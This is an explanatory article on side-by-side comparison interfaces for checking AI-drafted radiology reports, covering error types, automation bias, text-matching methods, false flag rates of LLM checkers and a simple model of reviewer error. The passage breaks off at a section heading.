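# Comparing human-validated and AI-suggested reports side by side, and the effect on reviewer error

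## What a comparison interface is and which errors it is meant to catch

AI systems now write first drafts of many documents that a human reviewer must approve before anyone acts on them, including X-ray reports, replies to patients and police reports. The reviewer usually receives a single draft and edits it. A comparison interface is a review tool that shows her two versions of a report, or marks the differences between them, before she decides. The idea is that a disagreement between the versions may draw her attention to a mistake she would miss in a single fluent draft.

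It is still mostly unknown whether showing the two reports side by side reduces reviewer error. No published trial seems to have compared the number of errors missed by reviewers who saw a human-approved report next to the AI's version with the number missed by reviewers who saw only the AI's version. The evidence comes from related tasks, mostly in radiology, and much of it measures something other than errors.

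### One X-ray, two reports

An invented case will help define the terms. A patient with a cough has a chest X-ray, which shows a little fluid around the left lung, a small nodule in the upper right lung, and intact ribs. An AI system and a radiologist each describe the image without seeing the other's text.

| | What the X-ray shows | AI draft | Independent human report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Small amount, left | Small amount, left | Small amount, right |
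| Ribs | Intact | Fracture of the left sixth rib | Intact |
| Nodule | Upper right lung | No mention | Upper right lung |

The machine's text is an AI draft, or AI-suggested report, until someone approves it. The radiologist's text is an independent human report because he wrote it without seeing the draft. Either one becomes a validated report once a qualified person has checked and approved it. A validated report has been through this procedure but can still be wrong. For example, if the radiologist signs his text as it stands, the validated report will place the fluid on the wrong side.

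The invented fracture is a commission error, a false statement in the report. The missing nodule is an omission error, an important finding that the report leaves out. A reviewer can read "left sixth rib", look at the rib and find nothing wrong with it, but nothing in the AI draft prompts her to check the upper right lung for the nodule.

The radiologist's mistake is harder to classify. "Fluid on the right" is a false statement, and it also leaves out the fluid on the left, so a study could count it as one error or two. In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem with a finer list of twelve kinds of error, which they drew up with three radiologists. The list includes a false finding, a false denial of a real finding, and a wrong location, severity or measurement.

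A reviewer who sees both texts has three disagreements to settle. Deciding which report is right is called arbitration, and she needs the X-ray to do it. If she trusts the human text throughout, she correctly deletes the fracture and adds the nodule, but she also moves the fluid to the wrong side. That last edit is a false correction, a change that makes correct text wrong. If both reports had omitted the nodule, no disagreement would have prompted her to look for it.

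### Three comparisons that look alike

"Comparing an AI report with a validated one" can mean at least three things, and they expose different errors.

One kind of comparison interface sets the AI draft beside an independent human report on the same X-ray. Disagreements between the two can expose errors of commission and omission in either text. This works best if people and machines make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that their mistakes only partly overlap. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, had 16 radiologists correct AI-written and human-written chest X-ray reports. Wrong findings were among the main problems the radiologists cited in both kinds of faulty report, along with wrong locations in the AI reports and wrong severity in the human ones.

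Many of the disagreements turn out not to matter. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software read each image, extracted the findings from the radiologist's signed report, and flagged cases where the report seemed to omit something. It flagged 5,289 of them, or 21.1%. A radiologist on the vendor's staff reviewed these at about three seconds each and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as clinically relevant misses, or one for roughly every 150 flags. Some flags were due to wording, since a radiologist who writes "known extensive disease" has not listed each finding separately.

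AI output and radiologists' reports disagreed even more often in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), differing in 546 of 650 scans. The specialist who arbitrated sided with the original report in all but two. In both studies, the AI was used to check a finished human report. In a comparison interface for AI drafts, the human checks the AI's report instead, so these proportions may not carry over.

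Another activity is to compare the AI draft with the same text after a person has edited it. This can look identical on screen, but it shows only what the reviewer changed. If she deletes the fracture and overlooks the nodule, the software marks the deletion but not the nodule, which is absent from both versions. It also marks a false correction in the same colour as a good edit.

Hospitals already make this comparison to train junior doctors. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, used a tool at University Hospital Basel that compares a trainee's draft with the version a senior radiologist approved. Across 78,625 reports, the seniors changed an average of 4.1 words per report, most often "left", "right", "one" and "none". (In German the last two are *eine* and *keine*, which speech recognition easily confuses.) These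 were human drafts, and the counts include text that seniors only moved or added. It is also hard to judge the quality of the drafts from these counts. Neuroradiology reports averaged 9.2 changed words and breast imaging reports 1.5, which could reflect worse drafts, harder scans or stricter seniors.

The last activity is to compare the AI draft with a validated report from a different case, used as an example of a good report. A reviewer might notice that the example comments on the size of the heart and the draft does not, and check the heart. But another patient's report contains no evidence about this patient. The most similar aid for which there is data is the structured template, a form with headings and often with normal findings already filled in. In Basel, departments that used such templates had 0.2 changed words per report in the findings section, compared with 2.0 in departments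 that wrote free prose. Left and right were still among the most common corrections. A template can remind the author to name a side, but it contains no information on which side is correct.

### How reviewers work with the texts

Editing in place is the simplest arrangement. The AI draft fills the report window, and the reviewer changes whatever she disagrees with. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), for instance, an AI model filled in a reporting template for chest X-rays, and the readers could adopt or modify its suggestions. The researchers warned them that the model was a work in progress and could make mistakes. A comparison interface has to catch more errors than editing in place does. Editing in place seems weakest at catching omissions, because the reviewer has to think of the missing finding herself.

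A two-column view shows both reports on the screen and leaves the reviewer to find the differences. Other tools mark the differences. The Basel tool shows deletions in red and additions in green. *The importance of educational tools and a new software solution* (Salhöfer, Haubold and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar program, DiffTool, which also gives the extent of the changes as a percentage. Both programs compare successive versions of one text. Two reports by different authors may share hardly a sentence, so software must first match the passages that describe the same finding. If reviewers skim unmarked text, they may also miss errors that both reports share, since only differences are marked.

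Alternatively, the reviewer writes her own report before seeing the AI version. Her text is then an independent human report, but she loses most of the time that the draft was supposed to save. The AI version can appear before she signs or, as in the study by Topff and colleagues, after. *VLM Use Cases for Radiology Imaging* (2024), a design study with 13 radiologists and clinicians, lists drafting and checking as separate concepts, called "Draft Report Generation" and "Augmented Report Review".

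### Miss rate and false correction

Two numbers describe how well a review went.

- Miss rate = errors still present after review ÷ errors in the draft
- False correction rate = correct statements the reviewer made wrong ÷ correct statements in the draft

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) call the same two errors undercorrection and overcorrection. They asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted each figure, but they had prepared the figures by hand and made some of them wrong.

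Researchers usually measure a miss rate by planting errors on purpose, because the calculation needs a known number of errors to divide by. The method of Rao and colleagues could supply planted errors for X-ray reports. A language model inserts three plausible errors into each genuine report, and the pipeline keeps the original for reference. Scoring corrections to a report is more complicated than scoring a yes-or-no check. A reviewer may spot an error and replace it with a different one, which should count as a miss, or may add a finding that is not there. This second kind of false correction has no obvious denominator, so it is safer to give the raw counts as well.

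Both numbers are necessary. Imagine two groups that review the same 20 drafts, which contain 10 errors and 200 correct statements.

| | Editing alone | Comparison interface |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left in | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Correct statements made wrong | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Errors in the approved reports | 5 | 7 |

The comparison group has a far lower miss rate but still approves worse reports. The error counts can't be inferred from time, satisfaction or reader preference, though these may be worth knowing for other reasons. Suppose the comparison group also took 20 minutes longer, liked its software better and produced the version that readers preferred in 12 of 20 pairs. All of that could be equally true if the table's two columns were swapped.

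Published results support this. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long participants spent on the task and how accurate they were. When they sorted participants into quartiles and controlled for other factors, the slower ones missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Salhöfer and colleagues surveyed 18 trainees, of whom 14 were very satisfied with DiffTool and 14 thought it had improved their training. They did not count errors, so the survey doesn't show whether the reports got better.

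Preference can hide a difference in error rates, though it is the most tempting substitute for counting errors because it seems to measure quality. In the study by Tanno and colleagues, at least one of two radiologists preferred the AI report to the original in over 60% of cases. Yet *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a 2026 review, gives that study's average rates of clinically significant errors as 0.29 per AI report and 0.10 per original. These averages do not prove that anyone preferred the report with more errors in a given pair, but the preference figure alone would not have revealed the difference.

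The same caution applies to *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), where junior radiologists either worked from AI-written reports or drafted their own. The AI-assisted reports had a higher mean quality score (4.37 against 4.11), but the scores don't show how many of the AI's errors the juniors caught and how many they passed on to the senior radiologist who finalised the reports.

### Automation bias and anchoring

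The usual explanation for a competent reviewer leaving the invented fracture in is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, treat it as a risk to human autonomy and see evidence for it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They add that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

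Their main example is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction meant the extra work of typing in the right value. They describe this finding accurately but leave out that the same participants also made fewer false corrections. These participants' overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw figures (68% against 66%) and no different in the regression.

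Older research on automation also uses the terms omission and commission error, but for errors made by the user. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 article on hiring software, takes its definitions from that research. A user commits an omission error when she fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when she follows a wrong instruction from the system. The X-ray case involves omission in both senses, since the AI leaves out the nodule and the reviewer then fails to notice. Keeping the draft's errors separate from the reviewer's is still useful, because a miss rate is the share of the draft's errors that the reviewer fails to catch.

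A missed error alone does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have missed the nodule without AI. Over-reliance means doing worse with AI help than without it on cases where the AI is wrong, so researchers need a comparison group or a reading without AI. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), which had such a control, found that correct computer advice reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%, compared with no advice. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the user fails to use correct help. An example is a reviewer who replaces the AI's correct "left" with the radiologist's "right".

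Anchoring is the pull of the first answer people see on the judgement they make afterwards. That answer need not come from a machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one experiment, which makes them easier to tell apart. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen.

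For automation bias they counted the cases in which an expert had been right alone and then gave way to a wrong AI estimate, which came to about 7%. For anchoring they asked how far the AI's number pulled the final answer. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − initial estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it entirely. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model built on the same idea and found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and more under time pressure.

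How much of this counts as bias is debatable. Moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally sensible, as Rosbach and colleagues note, and people move towards the advice whether it is good or bad. They also regard anchoring on a machine's answer as part of automation bias, so the two overlap. A percentage is also much simpler than a report, in which one sentence can be right and the next wrong.

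The distinction still matters for a comparison interface. If the reviewer favours the AI draft because a machine wrote it, she should favour it whichever report she reads first, and hiding the source might help. If she favours whichever report she reads first, showing her the human report first would anchor her to that report instead, even if it names the wrong side. Bengio and colleagues mention slow, deliberate thinking as a way to counter anchoring on the first suggestion. They also mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff over-rely on an AI system, as a way to monitor the problem. They do not list a second, independently written report as a remedy.

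## How the tools match two reports and display the differences

When a comparison interface finds disagreements for the reviewer, it splits each report into single statements, pairs statements about the same thing, classifies each pair, ranks the differences by importance and displays them. A mistake at any step can hide a real disagreement or show one that doesn't exist.

### From two texts to a list of differences

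Suppose the AI draft on the invented X-ray reads:

> Small left pleural effusion. Fracture of the left sixth rib. The heart is normal in size. No pneumothorax.

The radiologist's independent report reads:

> Heart size is within normal limits. Small amount of fluid around the right lung. No rib fracture. Nodule in the right upper lobe. No pneumothorax.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air there.

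Splitting is easy here because each sentence contains one claim. But radiologists also write "No effusion or pneumothorax", where "no" applies to both conditions. If the software splits that sentence at "or" and keeps "pneumothorax" on its own, it records a pneumothorax that the radiologist reported as absent.

Next the software pairs the statements and classifies each pair.

| AI draft | Independent human report | Class |
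|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Same |
| The heart is normal in size | Heart size is within normal limits | Different in wording only |
| Small left pleural effusion | Small amount of fluid around the right lung | Contradictory |
| Fracture of the left sixth rib | No rib fracture | Contradictory |
| No statement | Nodule in the right upper lobe | Present in only one |

The two statements about fluid share only the word "small". If the software fails to pair them, it will list an effusion reported only by the AI and a fluid collection reported only by the radiologist. A reviewer who takes these for separate findings might accept both, and the approved report would then place fluid on both sides of the chest.

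Omissions are also hard to classify. The nodule is missing from the AI draft, so the software puts it in the "present in only one" class. If the draft had included "the lungs are clear", the same nodule would be a contradiction. Similarly, a radiologist who sees intact ribs may not mention them, and then nothing in the radiologist's report contradicts the fracture the AI invented.

A sensible rule is to rank differences by whether they would change what happens to the patient. The nodule, the fracture and the side of the fluid then go at the top, and the wording of the heart sentence goes at the bottom or is hidden. Ranking is risky, because the reviewer may never see a difference that the software wrongly ranks as trivial.

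### Matching word by word

Comparing the words themselves takes the least computation of any way to find differences. Many difference viewers find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The viewer leaves those words unmarked and marks the rest as deleted from one text or added in the other.

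To find the series, the software fills in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. L is 0 if either text is empty. Otherwise:

- if word i and word j are the same, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1
- if they differ, L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1)

Here is the table for "No acute rib fracture" and "Acute rib fracture", ignoring capitals.

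| | acute | rib | fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **no** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **acute** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **rib** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **fracture** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell holds the length, 3. The software then works back from that cell and steps diagonally wherever the row and column words match, which pairs "fracture", "rib" and "acute". The word "no" is unmatched, so the viewer marks it as deleted.

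For texts of m and n words, the number of marked words is m + n − 2L. This number has little to do with how much the meaning has changed:

| Texts compared | Words marked | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The heart is normal in size" and "Heart size is within normal limits" | 6 of 12 | None |
| "Small left pleural effusion" and "Small amount of fluid around the right lung" | 10 of 12 | Left becomes right |
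| "No acute rib fracture" and "Acute rib fracture" | 1 of 7 | Reversed |

The comparison puts six marks on the harmless rewording and one on the reversed diagnosis, an error that does occur in practice. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, give "fracture" in place of "no fracture" as an example of the dropped words they wanted software to catch.

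The common series has to keep its word order. A sentence that moves from the top of the report to the bottom therefore shows up as a deletion and an addition, even if nobody changed a word of it.

Word-level marking still works fairly well for two versions of one text, since most words match and the few marks stand out. A developer could also add extra emphasis to a short list of words that are dangerous to get wrong, such as "no", "left" and "right". When the reports were written independently, the tool marks almost everything, as in the fluid example, and the one contradiction is hard to spot among the synonyms.

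### Matching by meaning

A tool can instead look for differences in meaning. *SwissGov-RSD* (2025), a test set for this, defines the task as identifying which parts of two texts differ in meaning, rather than giving the pair a single similarity score. A single score would be of little use to a reviewer. If two reports differ only in which side the fluid is on, the score would be high and wouldn't show her where to look.

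One approach gives each word a difference score. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, compared several ways to do this without training a model on labelled examples. The most accurate measured how well each word aligns with some word in the other text. "Effusion" should align with "fluid" and get a low score, while a "nodule" mentioned in only one report should get a high one. They built their test documents by recombining sentences such as headlines and image captions, so the results may not carry over to medical reports. Longer texts made the task harder. They also point out that it is sometimes unclear which word causes a difference. "The ribs are intact" contradicts "there is a rib fracture", but no single word causes the contradiction.

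A large language model can compare two reports without word scores, taking both in one prompt and listing the differences in ordinary sentences. The list may be incomplete or wrong, and some developers add a more mechanical check. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) combines a language model with named-entity recognition, software that picks out technical terms, so the comparison is based partly on the clinical terms in both reports. The method gives junior doctors a score and written feedback on how their preliminary report differs from the final one.

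### GPT-4o on residents' drafts

The most detailed test of a language model in this role comes from breast imaging. For *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025) collected 35,755 pairs of reports, each with a draft by a resident (a doctor training in radiology) and the final version by the attending (the senior radiologist responsible). They aimed to give residents automatic feedback. As with the trainees' drafts in Basel, the differences show only what the senior radiologist changed.

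They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the differences in 5,000 of the pairs, and then had it extract the most common kinds of error from its own summaries. Unclear descriptions came first (35%), followed by inconsistent terminology (32%) and missing key findings (28%). These percentages are the model's own tally. From them the researchers defined three error types to test:

- Inconsistent findings: the resident leaves out or adds a finding, compared with the attending's report.
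- Inconsistent descriptions: the resident omits or misuses a term from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary and scoring system for breast imaging.
- Inconsistent diagnoses: the resident's BI-RADS score does not fit the resident's own description.

The prompt for findings and descriptions contained both reports and instructions to extract all findings, align them, compare the descriptions and explain each answer. This is close to the sequence above, but without a ranking step. The prompt for diagnoses contained only the resident's draft, so this part of the system checks the draft for internal consistency instead of comparing the two reports.

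A worked example in the prompt shows why it matters to compare meaning as well as wording. The resident reported a normal mammogram and recommended the next screening in a year. The attending noted a possible distortion in the right breast and asked for more images. The resident also measured a benign mass, which the attending covered with a general remark about benign cysts. A word-level viewer would mark both differences, but the prompt's model answer gives only the missed distortion as the reason for calling the findings inconsistent.

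Four attendings and four residents then judged 100 other pairs without seeing GPT-4o's answers. The table compares the model with the majority view of the attendings, leaving out ties. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Error type | Agreement with attendings | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent findings | 90.5% | 0.79 |
| Inconsistent descriptions | 78.3% | 0.55 |
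| Inconsistent diagnoses | 90.4% | 0.62 |

The percentages for findings and diagnoses are almost identical, but the kappas differ. Attendings saw an inconsistent diagnosis in only about 15% of pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them roughly 85% of the time. GPT-4o answered "yes" somewhat more often than the attendings for every error type. For descriptions, it answered "yes" in 44% of pairs, compared with 39% for the attendings.

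Verdone and colleagues probably made the task easier in one respect by excluding pairs with a Levenshtein distance of 50 or less. This distance is the minimum number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final report. Changing "left" to "right" takes four such edits, and deleting "no" and the space after it takes three. The study therefore left out any pair in which the attending had corrected only a slip of this kind, and it didn't measure how often GPT-4o would catch one in an otherwise unchanged report.

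After giving their own answers, the readers looked at GPT-4o's feedback and rated it helpful in 87% of evaluations. Among their written complaints directly about the model, 64% said its answer was wrong, 22% said it had confused one error type with another, 10% said it was too strict about style or interchangeable terms, and 4% said the difference did not matter clinically. Verdone and colleagues present the filtering of purely stylistic edits as an advantage over software that only highlights changed text, but GPT-4o evidently still flags some of these edits.

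It may be impossible to settle whether some differences between reports are significant. Some of the hospital's 18 teaching attendings in breast imaging give the size and position of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts". Verdone and colleagues regard the significance of such differences as subjective when they change neither the BI-RADS diagnosis nor the recommendation. The eight readers also agreed less about descriptions than about findings. Verdone and colleagues suggest having the model label these differences as possibly subjective, which seems more honest than a yes or no on significance.

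The study also treated the attending's report as correct without anyone rechecking the images. This may be good enough for teaching, but a comparison interface that did the same would settle every disagreement in favour of the human text, including the one about the side of the fluid. *RADAR* (2026), a test set for AI systems, comes closer to arbitration. Each case contains a CT scan, a preliminary report and a suggested edit, and the system must assess whether the scan supports the edit.

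### Columns, overlays and lists

In *Visual comparison for information visualization*, Gleicher, Albers and colleagues (2011) surveyed designs for comparing data and concluded that all of them combine three building blocks. Juxtaposition places the objects next to each other, superposition places one on top of the other, and explicit encoding computes the relationship between them and displays it.

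For reports, juxtaposition means a two-column view. It keeps both texts whole and readable, and it works however differently the authors write. Its drawback is that the viewer has to remember one object while looking at the other, as *AnimationDiff* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing computer-generated character animations, points out. In the invented case, the reviewer reads about fluid in the first line of the left column and has to remember the word "left" until she finds the fluid sentence in the right column.

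Superposition corresponds to tracked changes, which show deletions and additions in a single running text. The reviewer no longer has to look back and forth, but the overlay needs texts with a common base, such as two versions of one report. If the software laid a radiologist's separately written report over the AI draft, the reviewer would get an unreadable mixture of crossed-out and inserted sentences.

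A list of differences uses only explicit encoding. For the invented case, it would list the side of the fluid, the rib and the nodule. This is the shortest display and the only one that needs ranking. It also depends most on the software, because the reviewer sees only the disagreements that the matching step found. In the two-column view, she can still notice a difference that the software missed.

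Designers can mix these. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (2020) describes hybrids such as two overlaid diagrams with the shared parts in a different colour. A tool for reports might place matched statements side by side and colour the contradictions. Little evidence shows which mixture works best. Of the 127 papers the review covers, only 15 included user studies with quantitative results, and these concern data graphics, so applying any of this to prose reports is an extrapolation.

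### What users do with highlighted changes

TreeWriter, a writing program from the University of Toronto, uses one such hybrid. When its AI assistant proposes an edit, a window shows the original text on the left and the new version, with changes highlighted, on the right. The user can accept the proposal, or adjust it and see the highlights update. In *TreeWriter*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) had 12 students use both this program and Google Docs with the Gemini assistant. The students made six edits to a 4,000-word article and wrote an 800-word essay with each program.

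The students rated TreeWriter higher for control over edits (5.0 against 3.75 out of 7). One said the highlighted changes reduced the time and effort of editing, and another, while using Google Docs, asked for an external tool to show the differences. But many also said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely, even though the program made them confirm each one.

This is a small study by the program's own developers, who didn't plant errors or count the ones users missed. TreeWriter also arranges documents as a tree of sections, which Google Docs doesn't, so the higher rating for control may have little to do with highlighting. Other experiments test whether highlights reduce reviewer error. Encouragingly, one student writing about plagiarism noticed that the AI had recast it as "cheating", a small change in wording that altered the student's point.

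### How many flags are false

Most flags may be wrong, which would give a reviewer good reason to stop reading them closely. Suppose a hospital runs a checking tool on 1,000 reports, 20 of which contain one error each. The tool flags 80% of the reports with an error (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the correct reports unflagged (its specificity).

- True flags: 80% of 20 = 16
- False flags: 10% of 980 = 98

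Only 16 of the 114 flags are true, or 14%, and the tool still misses four errors. At a minute per flag, the reviewer spends more than an hour and a half on false alarms. The share of flags that are true is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 80% and changes the other two numbers.

| Reports with an error, per 1,000 | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
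|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 500 | 90% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

With 20 errors and 90% specificity, perfect sensitivity would raise the value only from 14% to 17%. Specificity matters much more because almost all reports are correct. According to *RADAR*, radiologists' reports contain discrepancies in 3–5% of routine readings, and the row with 50 errors is at the upper end of that range. The same tool looks excellent in the row with 500 errors, which is typical of laboratory tests, where researchers plant errors in half of the reports.

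Shen and colleagues found this drop when they tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. On 100 emergency reports, half of them with planted errors, 91.5% of its flags were correct. On 800 real reports, it flagged 207, and 117 of those (56.5%) contained true errors. That share is still high, probably because errors were common in these reports. The methods section describes the reports as unverified, although the abstract calls them verified. Shen and colleagues judged 17 of the 90 false flags potentially useful, for instance because they pointed to an unclear sentence.

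Planted errors can also mislead if a model can detect them from the wording alone. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes an early version of a checker in which researchers inserted errors into the report text, and a model that saw only the report scored well. The insertions may have left traces in the wording that a genuine mistake about the image might not leave. The later version gives the language model scores derived from the X-ray and has it look for disagreements between those scores and the report, so in effect it compares the report with a second reading in numerical form.

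Most checkers compare two parts of the same report rather than two separate readings. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), for example, gives a model the findings and the conclusion of a cancer scan report and prompts it to check whether they are consistent. The most detailed prompts list the errors to look for, such as a contradiction, a wrong side or site, or a wrong severity. The output is only true or false, so the reviewer would still have to find the error.

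Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to reduce the false flags. They compared three versions of a checker on 1,000 real reports from a public database, divided equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The simplest version gave the whole report to a large model, with one prompt to find errors and discard false alarms. The second first had a cheaper model remove headers, patient history and other surrounding text. The third also did this, but used one prompt to list possible errors and another to re-examine them in the context of the full report.

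| Version | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Text cleaned first | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Text cleaned, candidates re-examined | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The false flags fell by more than half without any loss of true ones. By the earlier arithmetic, specificity rose from roughly 82% to 92%. But physicians reviewed only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three versions missed. The result also depended on the model. When Kim and colleagues ran the most elaborate version on a smaller model, the positive predictive value fell to 8.1%.

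Many of the false flags were matching mistakes of the kind described above. One report recorded no masses in the low pelvis and later described tumours in the pelvic bones. The simpler versions flagged this as a contradiction because they did not distinguish the pelvic cavity from the bones around it. Re-examination removed that flag. In a sample of 30 false flags that remained after re-examination, 16 were for clinically equivalent wording, and 13 were for discrepancies without enough support. Harmless rewording is therefore a problem for language models too, though a smaller one than for word-level marking.

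Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported far better figures in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. They ran Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, on 95,582 Chinese reports from a hospital in Kunming, of which 4.6% contained an error. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, and 90% of the flags were correct. A specificity of exactly 99% would have produced about 910 false flags, and only 83% of all flags would have been correct, so the specificity before rounding must have been just under 99.5%.

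Some of the gap between the two studies may come from how they defined errors. Wang and colleagues counted misspellings and misnumbered lines as errors, whereas Kim and colleagues counted flags about minor spelling differences as false. Qwen3 was also less precise on errors that require comparing statements. It was right 75% of the time when it reported a contradiction between findings and conclusion, and 83% of the time when it reported a finding missing from one of the two sections. It was almost always right about technical slips such as wrong units. Wang and colleagues propose automatic alerts for factual slips, including naming the wrong side of the body, and prompts for human review for the rest. This ranks flags by reliability, but it can't replace a ranking by consequence because the study did not grade errors by clinical severity.

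Their definition of an error also excludes any finding that is missing from the entire report, since neither the model nor the radiologists who labelled the reports saw the images. The nodule in the invented case is such a finding, so a checker could read the whole AI draft and find it consistent.

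## When a second report exposes an error

An independent human report can expose the missing nodule if its author saw it, but it also adds new mistakes, such as putting the fluid on the wrong side. Whether comparison reduces errors overall depends mostly on how often both reports make the same mistake and how well the reviewer resolves their disagreements. A small model shows how much each factor matters.

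### A model for a single finding

Take one yes-or-no question, such as whether the left sixth rib has a fracture. The model needs four numbers:

- h = the chance that the human report is wrong
- a = the chance that the AI draft is wrong
- b = the chance that both are wrong
- q = the chance that the reviewer picks the right report when they disagree

With only two possible answers, two wrong reports must give the same wrong answer, so the reports disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The human report alone is wrong with chance h − b, and the AI draft alone with chance a − b, so the chance of a disagreement is

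D = h + a − 2b

Suppose the reviewer accepts whatever the reports agree on. All the shared errors then survive, and so does an error wherever she picks the wrong report:

final error = b + (1 − q)D

Suppose each report is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer picks the right one 80% of the time. (These numbers, like the others in this model, are illustrative, not measured.) If the two reports' errors are independent, b is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If both reports tend to be wrong on the same findings, b could be much higher, say 0.06. Here is what happens to 1,000 findings in each case.

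| | b = 0.01 | b = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Reports disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Disagreements settled wrongly | 36 | 16 |
| Errors after review | 46 | 76 |
| Final error | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The reports are equally accurate in both columns. When b is 0.06, the reviewer has fewer than half as many disagreements to settle, so the reports probably look more reliable to her. But she approves 30 more errors.

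Her arbitration also has to beat the simple rule of always siding with the human report. That rule is right in (a − b)/D of the disagreements and leaves her final error at h, the same as without the AI draft. It is right half the time when the two reports are equally accurate. When the human report is more accurate, the rule is right more often, and she needs a higher q to improve on it.

### Comparison against editing alone

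For a reviewer who sees only the AI draft, let d be the share of its errors that she catches and f the false correction rate. Then

final error = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

If she catches 60% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct statements, the final error is 0.04 + 0.009 = 0.049. If she catches only 40%, it rises to 0.069, and comparison becomes much easier to justify. Experiments that plant errors in AI drafts can measure d, the share of errors she catches.

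With d at 60%, comparison is better only if b + (1 − q)D is below 0.049. The next table gives the required q, again with both reports wrong 10% of the time.

| Chance that both are wrong (b) | Arbitration must be right more than |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78% of the time |
| 0.02 | 82% |
| 0.03 | 86% |
| 0.04 | 93% |
| 0.05 | Impossible |

In the last row, the shared errors alone exceed the errors left by editing, so even perfect arbitration would not help. With independent mistakes and a q of 80%, comparison prevents only three errors per 1,000 findings and requires someone to write a whole second report.

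A real reviewer might also check the passages on which the reports agree. If she edits them as effectively as she would edit a single draft, the final error at b = 0.06 falls from 0.076 to 0.049, the same as for editing alone. At b = 0.01 it rises slightly, from 0.046 to 0.048, because her false corrections in the agreed text outnumber the shared errors she catches. That assumption is probably generous, since agreement between the reports may reassure her and lower d for the errors they share.

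The yes-or-no assumption also matters because a catheter tip can be in many places, so two wrong reports may give different locations. Their disagreement then exposes both errors, but choosing either report would still leave the location wrong.

### Why the second author should not see the draft

Suppose the radiologist reads the AI draft before writing his own report. Working alone, he would have disagreed with the draft on 180 of 1,000 findings and been wrong on 90 of those. If he defers to the draft on half of the 180, he avoids 45 of his own errors and adopts 45 of the AI's.

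He is still wrong on 100 findings, so an audit of his reports would find no change in accuracy. But b has risen from 0.01 to 0.055, the disagreements have halved, and the final error after arbitration has risen from 0.046 to 0.073, so his report is much less useful as a check. Experiments on reading order can show how strong this influence is.

A validated report that began as the AI draft is an extreme case, because every error its editor missed is in both texts. With the editing figures above, an editor of 1,000 findings corrects 60 errors, introduces 9 and misses 40. A later reviewer who compares the edited report with the draft sees 69 differences, but none of them reveals the 40 missed errors. At 80% accuracy she settles about 14 differences wrongly, so 54 errors remain, compared with 49 if she had accepted the edited report as it stood.

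### Double data entry

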